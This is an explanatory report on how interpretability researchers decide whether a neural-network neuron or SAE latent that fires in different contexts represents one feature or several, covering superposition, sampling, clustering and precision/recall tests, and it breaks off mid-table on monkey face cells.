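# When different activation contexts express one feature in a neural network

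## What it means for one unit to fire in different situations

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how those internal numbers produce the network's behaviour. Researchers often start by running many inputs through the network and noting which ones drive a single measurable element to a high value. Often those inputs seem to have nothing in common. Sometimes they do share a property that the network represents, and sometimes the element carries several unrelated signals. Researchers need to tell these cases apart because an explanation that treats two unrelated signals as one will cause errors in every later step that relies on it.

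A much-discussed case is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e (4e:55) of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. It fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on ways of picturing what a neuron responds to, showed it with cats, foxes and cars as an example of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) were firmer in *Zoom In*, writing that the neuron responds to the eyes and whiskers of a cat, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts, and "not some subtle shared feature".

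The evidence was a set of synthetic images. The method starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, and adjusts the image step by step to increase the activation. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. Photographs cannot show this, because they also contain things that merely accompany the cause. An extra term favours images that differ from one another, so each neuron yields several pictures. For a neuron in the later layer mixed5a, the pictures in *Feature Visualization* show balls that look quite different but are still one idea. For 4e:55, they show cats, foxes and cars. This is unusual even for its layer. According to the appendix of *Feature Visualization*, when neurons in that layer react to multiple concepts, the concepts usually still look alike.

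The 2020 verdict that the unit responds to unrelated things looks right. A cat's face and the front of a car are both symmetrical, with a pair of bright round spots, but cat legs have no such spots, and a rule about bright spots would not explain why whiskers appear in the synthetic images. Still, this kind of argument can only reject shared properties that somebody has thought of, so inputs can only be called unrelated as far as anyone can tell. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network may represent properties people do not yet understand, and imagine the protein-folding system AlphaFold picking up a chemical structure unknown to chemists.

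### Neurons, directions and latents

A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is high. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation at each token.

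The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which every weight but one is zero. If **a**(x) is the layer's activation for input x and **d** is a direction of length one, the dot product **d** · **a**(x) measures how far the point lies along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness, which a network may come to represent as one direction. The network then represents an input as strongly furry when the input's activation lies far along that direction.

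Much current work assumes that these contributions simply add up:

**a**(x) ≈ f₁(x)**d**₁ + f₂(x)**d**₂ + …

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly input x has that feature. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

The formula does not limit the number of features to the number of neurons. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using such overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in very small networks. When they gave a network five features and two dimensions, and made each feature absent 90 per cent of the time, training arranged the five directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions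 are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each absent neighbour. The network can tolerate this error because two features seldom occur together and the nonlinear function can filter out small readings. But any single axis through the pentagon has a positive reading for at least two of the five features, so a neuron aligned with such an axis will fire for unrelated things.

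Larger networks show similar arrangements. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars in layer mixed4c and, in the next layer, spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) identifies three neurons in the Pythia family of language models that fire on the phrase "social security". Each also fires on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the team observed.

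Superposition can explain why a neuron has unrelated triggers, but finding such a neuron does not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

If features share neurons, it makes sense to look for better elements to measure. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild a network's activations from a few active parts at a time. An encoder turns the activation **h** into a much longer list **z** in which most entries are zero, and a decoder D turns **z** back into an approximation of **h**. In the standard version, training minimises

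‖**h** − D(**z**)‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the list, and λ sets their relative weight. Each entry of **z** is a latent with its own direction in the decoder. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a related dictionary that uses the network's activity at one layer to predict what that layer and the later ones will add, which lets researchers trace links from one latent to another.

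Latents are often easier to describe than neurons, but they too can fire on inputs that look unrelated. The set of latents also depends on the size of the dictionary. With a larger dictionary, several narrow latents may replace a broad one (feature splitting), or the broad latent may stop firing on cases that narrower latents now cover (feature absorption). From here on, "unit" means either a neuron or a latent.

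### What "feature" refers to

Researchers use the word "feature" for quite different things, and the question whether a unit expresses one feature changes with the usage.

Olah and colleagues define a feature as "a scalar function of the input". By this definition 4e:55 is already one feature, since its activation is a number that depends on the image, and they need further terms ("meaningful", "pure", "polysemantic") to describe what is unusual about it. Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" to mean an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. In their usage, 4e:55 fires for several features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use the word for a unit of an SAE, also called a latent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this as the dominant usage today, and lists it alongside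 neurons, directions and the nodes of a circuit. If a feature is simply a latent, then every latent expresses exactly one feature by definition, whatever contexts it activates in.

Elhage and colleagues were not satisfied with either of the first two options. If any function counts, then "cat plus car" is a feature, though it looks like a mixture of two. If only humanly understandable properties count, the definition excludes properties people don't yet understand. They settled on a working definition, which they call slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This gives the intuitively correct answer for 4e:55, because a large enough network is expected to have separate neurons for cats and for cars. But the definition is hard to apply to a particular unit, because the larger network usually isn't available to inspect.

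A more practical remedy is to use separate words. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes the pattern in the input, the vector that encodes it and the number that measures how strongly it is present. From here on, "feature" means the property or variable that a unit or direction is said to represent, never the unit itself. "Latent" means a dictionary element, which some sources call a feature. A feature need not have an everyday name. Barez and colleagues likewise describe a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that stays identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a phrase for it.

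### Faceted and polysemantic units

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish faceted neurons from polysemantic ones in an appendix. A basic way to look for polysemantic neurons is to gather the texts that strongly activate a neuron and sort them into clusters. Several clusters suggest several meanings, but the clusters may be related. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons has three clusters but plausibly one meaning, cutlery, so they call it faceted. A neuron that fires on the unrelated topics of dice and poetry is polysemantic. They concede that this is "currently a subjective definition", because nobody has said what it takes for clusters to share a meaning, and they leave a formal definition to future work.

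The concession is important, even though it appears in an appendix, because any list of contexts fits some description, even if it is only "dice or poetry". Philosophers call a related puzzle the disjunction problem: if both A and B cause a state, why does it represent A rather than "A or B"? "Cutlery" sounds more natural, but that isn't enough to justify it. Its advantage is that we can test it on new words, since it implies that the neuron will fire on "teaspoon" and "cake fork" but not on "napkin", which appears in the same sentences. We can't use "dice or poetry" to predict how the neuron will respond to any third kind of text.

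Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if it has large activations for two distinct concepts and if intervening on those activations changes the behaviour associated with both. This excludes a neuron that activates on dice when nothing later in the network depends on that activation. They do not specify when two concepts are distinct, a question that Gurnee and colleagues also left open.

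This report uses "multifaceted" more narrowly than the 2020 glossary of Olah and colleagues, which applies the word to every unit that responds to several different cases. The glossary includes both "real" multifaceted units, such as a neuron for dog heads in any pose, and polysemantic ones, such as 4e:55. Here a unit is multifaceted only if the contexts that make it fire share a feature, and each of those contexts is a facet of that feature. A polysemantic unit fires for several unrelated features. Until it is known whether a unit is multifaceted or polysemantic, the neutral term for a kind of input that makes it fire is "activation context".

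### Four possible verdicts

An investigator with a list of activation contexts can reach one of four verdicts.

The contexts may share one property that the unit responds to wherever it occurs. The neuron that fires for different kinds of ball is a plausible example.

A network may also detect cases separately and then combine them for one use. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". Their example is a dog-head neuron that receives input from separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads.

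A third possibility is that the contexts share a surface cue that the label doesn't describe. In Llama 3.1, an open language model, Ronge and colleagues examined a latent with the automatic label "references to coffee". It fires on the token "coff", and therefore on "coffin". When they pushed the latent strongly down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent tracks a string of letters quite consistently, so the mistake is in the label. A different latent in an earlier layer of the same model fires on talk of coffee in English, German and Japanese, which no shared string of letters could explain.

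Finally, the unit may carry unrelated features, as 4e:55 does.

The verdicts lead to different predictions, which investigators can test in three ways. They can try new inputs, trace which earlier units make the unit fire, or change the unit's activity and watch the output. They can change the activity by ablation, which removes it or replaces it with an average, or by steering, which raises or lowers it.

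| Verdict | New inputs | What makes the unit fire | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared property | Fires in unsampled contexts that have the property | Largely the same earlier units in every context | The same kind of effect in every context |
| Separate cases joined for one use | Fires on new examples of the known cases; may miss a new case that fits the description | Different earlier units for each case | The same kind of effect in every context |
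| Shared surface cue | Fires wherever the cue occurs, even without the labelled property | Earlier units that detect the cue | Effects follow the cue and not the label |
| Unrelated features | Fires on the known kinds; no single description predicts another kind | Different earlier units for each feature | Different effects in different contexts |

Telling these cases apart takes more than one column. Joined cases and unrelated features look the same on the input side, since in both the unit has several separate routes to firing, but they differ in their effects. A shared property and a surface cue can look alike in both inputs and effects until somebody finds an input that has one without the other, such as a coffin or an espresso. The effects column also needs care, because a unit's outgoing weights are the same whatever made it fire. Its effects can differ between contexts only because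 other units active at the same time alter what later layers do with the signal.

Real units are also less tidy than the table. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on French text and also on French names in text that is not French. They also describe neurons for programming code, many of which stop firing inside code comments. They think the French neuron is probably monosemantic, meaning it has a single feature, but stress that this is hard to prove because a sufficiently rare second feature would not show up in a random sample of text. Olah and colleagues offer seven separate lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. They grant that some other stimulus might also activate those neurons, though it would have to be rare or activate them only weakly.

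## Collecting the situations in which a unit fires and grouping them

Any conclusion about a unit is limited by the inputs it is based on. Those inputs depend on which texts or images the investigator runs through the network and which of the resulting activations they keep. The common shortcut is to run one large dataset, sort the inputs by the unit's activation and examine the top ten or twenty. This takes little effort and starts with the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, but it can make the unit look much simpler than it is.

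### Sampling below the top

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small with two behaviours, one almost 50 times as common as the other among strongly activating examples. Ten of these examples drawn at random would include the rare behaviour only about 18 per cent of the time, while a hundred would include it about 86 per cent of the time. Foote therefore collected up to a hundred examples per neuron, keeping the first ones found that reached 75 per cent of the neuron's highest known activation. Because he didn't select the strongest hundred, weaker triggers could also appear.

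In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) rank text excerpts by the unit's average activation and take 1,000 of them at even steps between the 99th and the 100th percentile. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, they also wrote descriptions from each quarter of the ranking and measured how often a text written to fit the description activated the neuron more than a random control text did (0.5 is chance). The best of five descriptions scored 0.85 when the examples came from the top quarter, and between 0.69 and 0.74 when they came from the lower three. Descriptions borrowed at random from other neurons scored 0.65, so those from the lower quarters were only slightly better than random ones.

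Work on image networks also gives reason to be careful with weak activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each neuron's activations into bands and looks for a label for each band. The lowest band nearly always gets a label so general that it fits almost every image, and in untrained networks every band gets labels of this kind. Superposition is another reason for care, since weak activations may be interference from a feature with an overlapping direction.

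It makes sense to sample inputs in bands of activation, taking most examples from the upper bands and recording each example's activation value. Some inputs from the lowest band are useful too, because a description of the unit also has to explain when it does not fire.

### One neuron, three datasets

Sampling well within one dataset does not help if the dataset is narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* when they studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were historical statements that began with a date. In online novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had used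 only one of these datasets would have formed a simple but mistaken account of the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT: the Quora questions, two selections from Wikipedia and the novels. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, each drawn from a single dataset. A set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences picked at random, and the annotators did not know whether a set held top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and in 14 per cent of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82 per cent of cases.

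Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's representations. Sentences from the four datasets lie in regions distinct enough for a simple linear classifier to tell them apart, and within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences from one dataset that are furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another, even if the direction doesn't encode what they have in common. The top ten from another dataset may have something else in common.

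Unusual sentences worsened the illusion. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48 per cent of all top activations, although the illusion persisted when the team removed them. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one reporting about 0.6 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

The result may be weaker for some other kinds of unit. The "neurons" in this experiment are coordinates of BERT's output vector, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that nothing pushes a network's features to align with coordinates that have no nonlinearity of their own. That would explain why random directions did just as well. A neuron with its own nonlinearity, or a latent trained to be sparse, might respond to a more consistent pattern across datasets, but an investigator has to check this.

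Some directions in BERT do track something general, and the evidence for this came from the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided the sentences into fifths by activation and counted how often particular words appeared in each fifth. For 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths in all four datasets. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in a single dataset 1.7 per cent of the time, and almost never in all four.

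The investigator needs a separate ranking for each dataset, with the activation values attached so that the lists can be compared. When the team compared a neuron's top ten activations in one dataset with its top ten in another, the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, one dataset's top ten lay entirely above the other's, so a pooled list would again have shown a single theme.

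### From a pile of examples to groups

A few hundred examples are too many to take in by eye, so researchers group them with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm needs an embedding of each example, which is a list of numbers, so that it can treat examples with nearby embeddings as similar. It also needs a rule for how many groups to make.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, worked out an early version for an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For an output neuron such as the one for "grocery store", the procedure runs as follows:

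1. Take all the training images of that class, about 1,300, and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in the layer just before the output.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together.
3. Split the resulting map into ten groups with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest one.
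4. Average the 15 images closest to each centre, and use the blurry result as the starting point for a synthetic image that activates the neuron.

For "grocery store", this gives separate pictures of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. Starting from random noise tends to mix these scenes together. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of groups to ten by hand and judged the pictures by eye, without a numerical score.

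The groups here are more or less guaranteed to be facets of one feature, because every image came from a class that people had labelled "grocery store". The team also applied the method to neurons inside the network, using the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that most activated each neuron. Those images don't share a label, and k-means will return ten groups whether the neuron responds to one feature or several.

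PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, applies a similar idea to language models and gives each unit several descriptions. A separate language model, gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, turns each of the 1,000 sampled excerpts into an embedding, and k-means sorts the excerpts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro is then given the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the activating words marked, and writes a short description. Because the number of groups is always five, it can't indicate whether a unit is polysemantic. PRISM instead measures how similar the five descriptions are to one another and treats low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity.

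For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on the test of fitting texts against control texts, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes one description per neuron. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.71 and 0.55. The advantage disappeared for SAE latents. PRISM tied with a rival method at 0.57 on latents from GPT-2 Small and scored 0.54 against 0.58 on those from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs. The comparison also flatters PRISM, because it sets the best of five attempts against a single attempt. The team's own checks on GPT-2 XL show how much this matters:

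| Descriptions per neuron | Score of the best one | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 5, borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Choosing the best of five raises the score of even borrowed descriptions from 0.52 to 0.65. The average score falls as the number of groups grows. Kopf and colleagues attribute this to coherent patterns being split across groups, as we would expect if many neurons have fewer than five things to describe.

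Seven people labeled the groups for eight units and rated how similar the labels were. Their ratings broadly followed PRISM's own similarity scores. For one latent, every label mentioned time. However, the participants worked with groups PRISM had already made, so their agreement supports the labels but does not test the grouping.

One of the team's main examples leaves open whether a neuron's different contexts express one feature. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM described it as firing on quantities and periods of time, on personal experiences or opinions, and on "a" or "an" before certain nouns. All three descriptions scored at least 0.98, and Kopf and colleagues count the neuron as polysemantic. They may be right, but a neuron that fired only on "a" and "an" could also score well on all three if texts about an hour's wait or a bad experience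 use those words more than the control texts do.

### Letting the algorithm choose the number

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters written descriptions of when a neuron activates, without fixing the number of groups in advance. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron, writes broad explanations of it, and splits these into single conditions, each a sentence of the form "This neuron activates when …". OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeds the sentences, and HDBSCAN groups them by finding dense regions, which can leave isolated points ungrouped. The user sets only a minimum group size, here two. GPT-4o then rewrites one sentence from each group up to five times to improve its score.

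The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those a simulator predicts from the description. Rewriting raised the average scores per layer by 0.05 to 0.10, to 0.39–0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.55–0.66 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.56–0.59 for Qwen3 4B. Llama's neurons had about five groups each on average, and the other two models' neurons had 2 to 2.5. In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues compare NeuronScope only with a version that skips the rewriting. Both versions use the same groups, so the gain isn't evidence that the groups are right.

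There is some reason to doubt that the groups are distinct behaviours. An earlier method had described neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama as firing on the names of certain American cities, among them Corvallis, Auburn, Stillwater and Rolla. All four are university towns. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and towns anywhere in the world. These describe the same thing with increasing breadth. When a method groups written descriptions of a neuron, two wordings of one behaviour can end up as two groups.

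*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also drops the preset number of groups, using a method for image networks that sets the number automatically for each neuron. Because the method avoids calculation rules that work for only one type of network, Lee and colleagues could compare polysemanticity in convolutional networks and in transformers, the two main designs for image models.

Automatic methods still depend on settings. Hierarchical clustering merges the closest examples first and stops at a chosen distance. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (2023), one neuron's examples form two groups if merging stops at any distance from about 16 to 28, and three if it stops at 15. *DPMI* infers the number of groups with a statistical model and combines it with a measure of how far apart they are to produce a score. On a toy benchmark, this score had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the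 known answer. The correlation was only 0.255 on a small network trained to do modular arithmetic, where mathematical analysis supplied an independent answer.

A simple safeguard is to run the same procedure on data that should have no structure. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) includes such a comparison in its score for image neurons, so groups count only if they are clearer than those expected by chance.

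### Similar for whom?

The choice of embedding matters at least as much as the choice of clustering algorithm. PRISM and NeuronScope both rely on a separate model that learned which texts people would call similar, and this may not match how the unit under study responds. The "coff" latent of Ronge and colleagues responds to "coffee" and "coffin" alike, but a text encoder would place a sentence about coffee far from one about a funeral, so they would end up in two groups. Conversely, two excerpts from one recipe will lie close together even if the unit fires on "fork" in the first and on a comma in the second.

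Foote's alternative uses the network's own numbers. Let **h** be the vector that reaches a neuron for a given input and **w** the neuron's input weights. The neuron embedding is their product taken entry by entry:

**e** = **h** ⊙ **w**

The next step in calculating the neuron's activation is to add up the entries of **e**, so each entry of **e** shows how much the corresponding entry of **h** contributed. Entries of **h** with weights near zero contribute almost nothing.

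Suppose, to simplify, that **h** has three entries, for cutlery, cooking and crime. The word "knife" might give (2, 3, 0) in a recipe and (2, 0, 3) in a court report. Foote measures distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which here is 0.69. His procedure merges groups that are less than 0.5 apart, so it would keep these two separate. For a neuron with weights (1, 0, 0), which responds only to cutlery, both embeddings become (2, 0, 0), so the distance is zero and the two examples fall into one group.

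Across GPT-2 Small, weighting the vectors in this way reduced the typical distance within groups from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73. These results are encouraging, but the weighted and unweighted distances are measured in different spaces, and tighter groups are not necessarily more accurate.

*DUNE* (2026) also uses only information from inside the network, and groups examples by how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the activation. It assumes that when two distinct concepts activate the same unit, the network has detected them with different earlier units. This may well be true, but different earlier units can also detect variants of a single concept. For example, grouping by contribution would split the examples of InceptionV1's dog-head neuron into left-facing and right-facing heads, even though both groups show dog heads.

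### Why counting groups does not settle the matter

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, mentions image neurons that fire on both dice and poetry. A clustering algorithm might well find two groups for such a neuron and three for the neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons. By that count, the cutlery neuron would be more polysemantic. A looser threshold would merge the cutlery into one group, but loosening it further would eventually merge dice and poetry too, since hierarchical clustering ends with everything in a single group.

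The distances between groups look more promising, since a short distance suggests that two groups belong together, but that still needs to be tested. Knives should lie closer to forks than dice do to poetry. However, closeness in a text encoder's space mostly reflects which words appear together, so napkins would also lie close to forks.

People who group contexts by hand have the same difficulty. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that "airplane" and "airport" can count as two concepts or as one, aviation. Yet it classes a neuron that fires on donuts and carrots as polysemantic, though someone else might have grouped both under "food".

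Counting facets has led researchers to opposite conclusions about where in a network multifaceted neurons occur. Nguyen and colleagues judged from their synthetic pictures that neurons in higher layers had more facets. Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found more multifaceted neurons in the lower layers of another ImageNet classifier. Her measure depends on how evenly a neuron's top 100 images are spread over ImageNet's object classes. By that standard, an early-layer neuron with only one feature, a slanted edge, is highly multifaceted, because cars, birds and chairs all have slanted edges.

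### What to record

The groups are therefore a starting point, and the next step is to look for one description that covers them and test it. Several details are easy to record at this stage but hard to reconstruct later.

For each example, the investigator should record the source dataset, the activation, and the exact word or image region where the unit fired. They should also note how many inputs they searched and how they chose the examples, because both affect which contexts they may have missed. If 1,000 randomly chosen firing examples contain no second context, then any such context probably makes up less than 0.3 per cent of the unit's firing on that dataset (with 95 per cent confidence). This estimate does not hold if the examples are the 1,000 strongest, and it does not extend to other datasets.

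The record of the grouping should include the embedding, the settings, the share of examples in each group, and the examples that fit no group, which may be the first sign of a rare context. It should also say whether the groups persist when the embedding or threshold changes. It should include inputs that resemble the firing examples but don't make the unit fire, since these will rule out more descriptions than more firing examples would. Part of every group should go into a separate file before anyone reads it, because an example that a person or a language model has used to write a description can no longer test that description.

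## Testing a single description on inputs it was not drawn from

The examples set aside from each group test only whether a description holds for more cases of the same kinds. Whoever wrote the description had already seen every kind, so these examples can't show whether the kinds belong together. To test that, an investigator has to withhold a whole group, write a description from the others, and use it to predict how the unit will respond to the withheld group.

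### Leaving out the spoons

An investigator studying the neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons might set aside the spoon examples and look only at the knives and forks. The descriptions "knife or fork" and "cutlery" fit these examples equally well, but "cutlery" predicts that the neuron will also fire on spoons and chopsticks, while "knife or fork" predicts that it won't.

A researcher can always repair the list. Once the unit has fired on spoons, they can change the description to "knife, fork or spoon", and after the chopsticks they can extend it again. The list then fits everything seen so far, but it never correctly predicts a new kind of input, because each addition comes after the observation that prompted it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) includes successful predictions beyond the original data among its criteria for good explanations in interpretability. It also warns that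 explanations built on SAEs may be ad hoc, because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary or letting more latents be active.

The investigator should write down predictions for the left-out group, for things that appeared in no group, such as chopsticks, and for close non-examples, such as napkins and plates. It also makes sense to decide whether chopsticks count as cutlery before seeing the result, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the answer that fits.

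Suppose the test comes out as follows (all the numbers are invented).

| Kind of input | Number tested | Unit fires on |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of knives and forks | 40 | 38 |
| Spoons, the left-out group | 40 | 36 |
| Chopsticks, an unseen kind | 20 | 14 |
| Napkins and plates, close non-examples | 40 | 4 |

Gurnee and colleagues summarise results of this sort by treating the unit as a detector for the labelled property. A true positive (TP) is an input that has the property and makes the unit fire. A false positive (FP) makes the unit fire without having the property, and a false negative (FN) has the property but does not make the unit fire. Then

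precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the fraction of inputs activating the unit that the label covers, and recall is the fraction of inputs covered by the label that activate the unit. The label "knife or fork" covers 40 inputs, and the unit fires on 38 of them, so recall is 38/40, or 0.95. But the unit fires on 92 inputs in total, so precision is 38/92, or 0.41. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

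| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knife or fork" | 38/92 = 0.41 | 38/40 = 0.95 | 0.58 |
| "Knife, fork or spoon" | 74/92 = 0.80 | 74/80 = 0.93 | 0.86 |
| "Cutlery" | 88/92 = 0.96 | 88/100 = 0.88 | 0.92 |
| "Things on a dining table" | 92/92 = 1.00 | 92/140 = 0.66 | 0.79 |

"Cutlery" has the best F1 score, but "knife, fork or spoon" is not far behind, because chopsticks make up only 20 of the 140 inputs. On those 20, "knife, fork or spoon" gives the right answer 6 times and "cutlery" 14 times. An overall score can hide the comparison that matters most, so it is better to report each kind of input separately.

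Without the napkins and plates, "cutlery" and "things on a dining table" would apply to the same 100 inputs and get the same scores. Precision also depends on how many napkins and plates the test contains. If there were ten times as many and the unit fired on them at the same rate, the precision of "cutlery" would drop from 0.96 to 0.69.

The six chopsticks that did not activate the unit might suggest how to refine the description. If they were holding up someone's hair, for example, "things people are eating with" would be a better description. The investigator would need new inputs to test it, having used these to write it.

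### What low precision can mean

According to Gurnee and colleagues, low precision with high recall means that either the unit is highly polysemantic or the model represents a more general feature than the label. "Knife or fork" shows this pattern in the invented example because the label is too narrow. But a unit that fired on 38 knives and forks and on 54 poems would have the same precision and recall. To tell these cases apart, the investigator has to look for a broader description that raises precision without losing much recall, and then test it on kinds of input that were not used to write it. "Cutlery" passes this test. For the unit that fires on knives, forks and poems, the best description may be a list of all three.

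High precision with low recall suggests that the unit responds to a more specific feature than its label describes. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "French" that actually responds to French nouns. In the table, the label "things on a dining table" shows this pattern.

Non-examples are difficult to choose because the test needs some that fit each rival description. Suppose a researcher thinks a unit responds to politicians. If every test input is a person's name, the results can't distinguish "politician" from "anything political", since a phrase like "the Democratic Party" never comes up. If the non-examples are random words, the results can't distinguish "politician" from "person", because few random words refer to people. The test needs both political phrases that don't refer to politicians and names of people who aren't politicians.

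Work on automated scoring often treats the description as the detector and the unit's firing as the correct answer, which swaps precision and recall relative to their use by Gurnee and colleagues. An overly broad description then has high recall and low precision. The rest of this section uses the terms as Gurnee and colleagues do, or describes the error in words.

### Sleek cats and sleek cars

Neuron 4e:55 fires on cats and cars. An introductory article by AISafety.info discusses a hypothetical proposal that the neuron represents "sleekness". If it does, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should activate it too. According to the article, researchers have run experiments like this on similar neurons, which activated only on cats and cars.

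Showing the neuron a snake or a ferret goes further than the original work, since *Feature Visualization* does not report such a test. Its evidence is synthetic images of cats, foxes and cars, and an earlier version of the introductory article, *What are polysemantic neurons?*, relied on images of that kind. These images count against the idea that the neuron detects sleekness, because the procedure could have produced a snake if that had raised the activation enough, and it didn't. But the procedure yields only a few images, all close to a maximum, so it could easily miss something that activates the neuron moderately.

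Sleekness would be easy to test directly, because ImageNet contains plenty of snakes and some ferrets, and a sleekness detector should respond strongly to both. The test should also include cats and cars that are not sleek, such as a long-haired Persian and a boxy old van, which should produce a weak response. Sleekness would probably fail, since it would not explain the whiskers and furry legs in the synthetic images.

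*Feature Visualization* describes such a check for another neuron, unit 143 in layer mixed4a. A single synthetic image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied images included one with upward curves and some without eyes, so the description became "fur texture". If that description is right, the neuron should also fire on things other than dogs that have a similar texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon close enough to dog fur in texture and colour to activate the neuron.

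*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a similar case. The nine images that most activated one unit were all human faces, but the unit also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion, so "human face" was too narrow a description.

### Face cells that respond to clocks

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem for decades. The inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects, contains neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to anything else. These "face cells" also respond, less strongly, to clocks and round fruit. They might represent faces and respond by mistake to things that resemble faces, or they might represent some visual property that faces, clocks and round fruit share.

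The weaker response to clocks doesn't settle this, because a face detector could make such mistakes. A stronger counterexample would be an image that nobody would call a face but that activates the cells as strongly as a face does. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, looked for such images with a method called XDream. A neural network generates pictures, the researchers record how a monkey's neuron responds to each one, and a search algorithm uses the responses to choose the next pictures. The network can produce shapes that match no real object.

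The evolved images activated face cells about as strongly as faces did. For one cell, human faces raised the firing rate by an average of 26 spikes per second above its background level, and the final evolved images raised it by 64. The team then showed people 39 images evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for cells that preferred other objects, along with photographs. To allow for the generator's unrealistic style, they also included faces that the generator had redrawn. Two of the six experiments asked directly about faces:

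| Images | Share of "yes" answers to "Is there a face in this image?" | Average rating for how face-like they are, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
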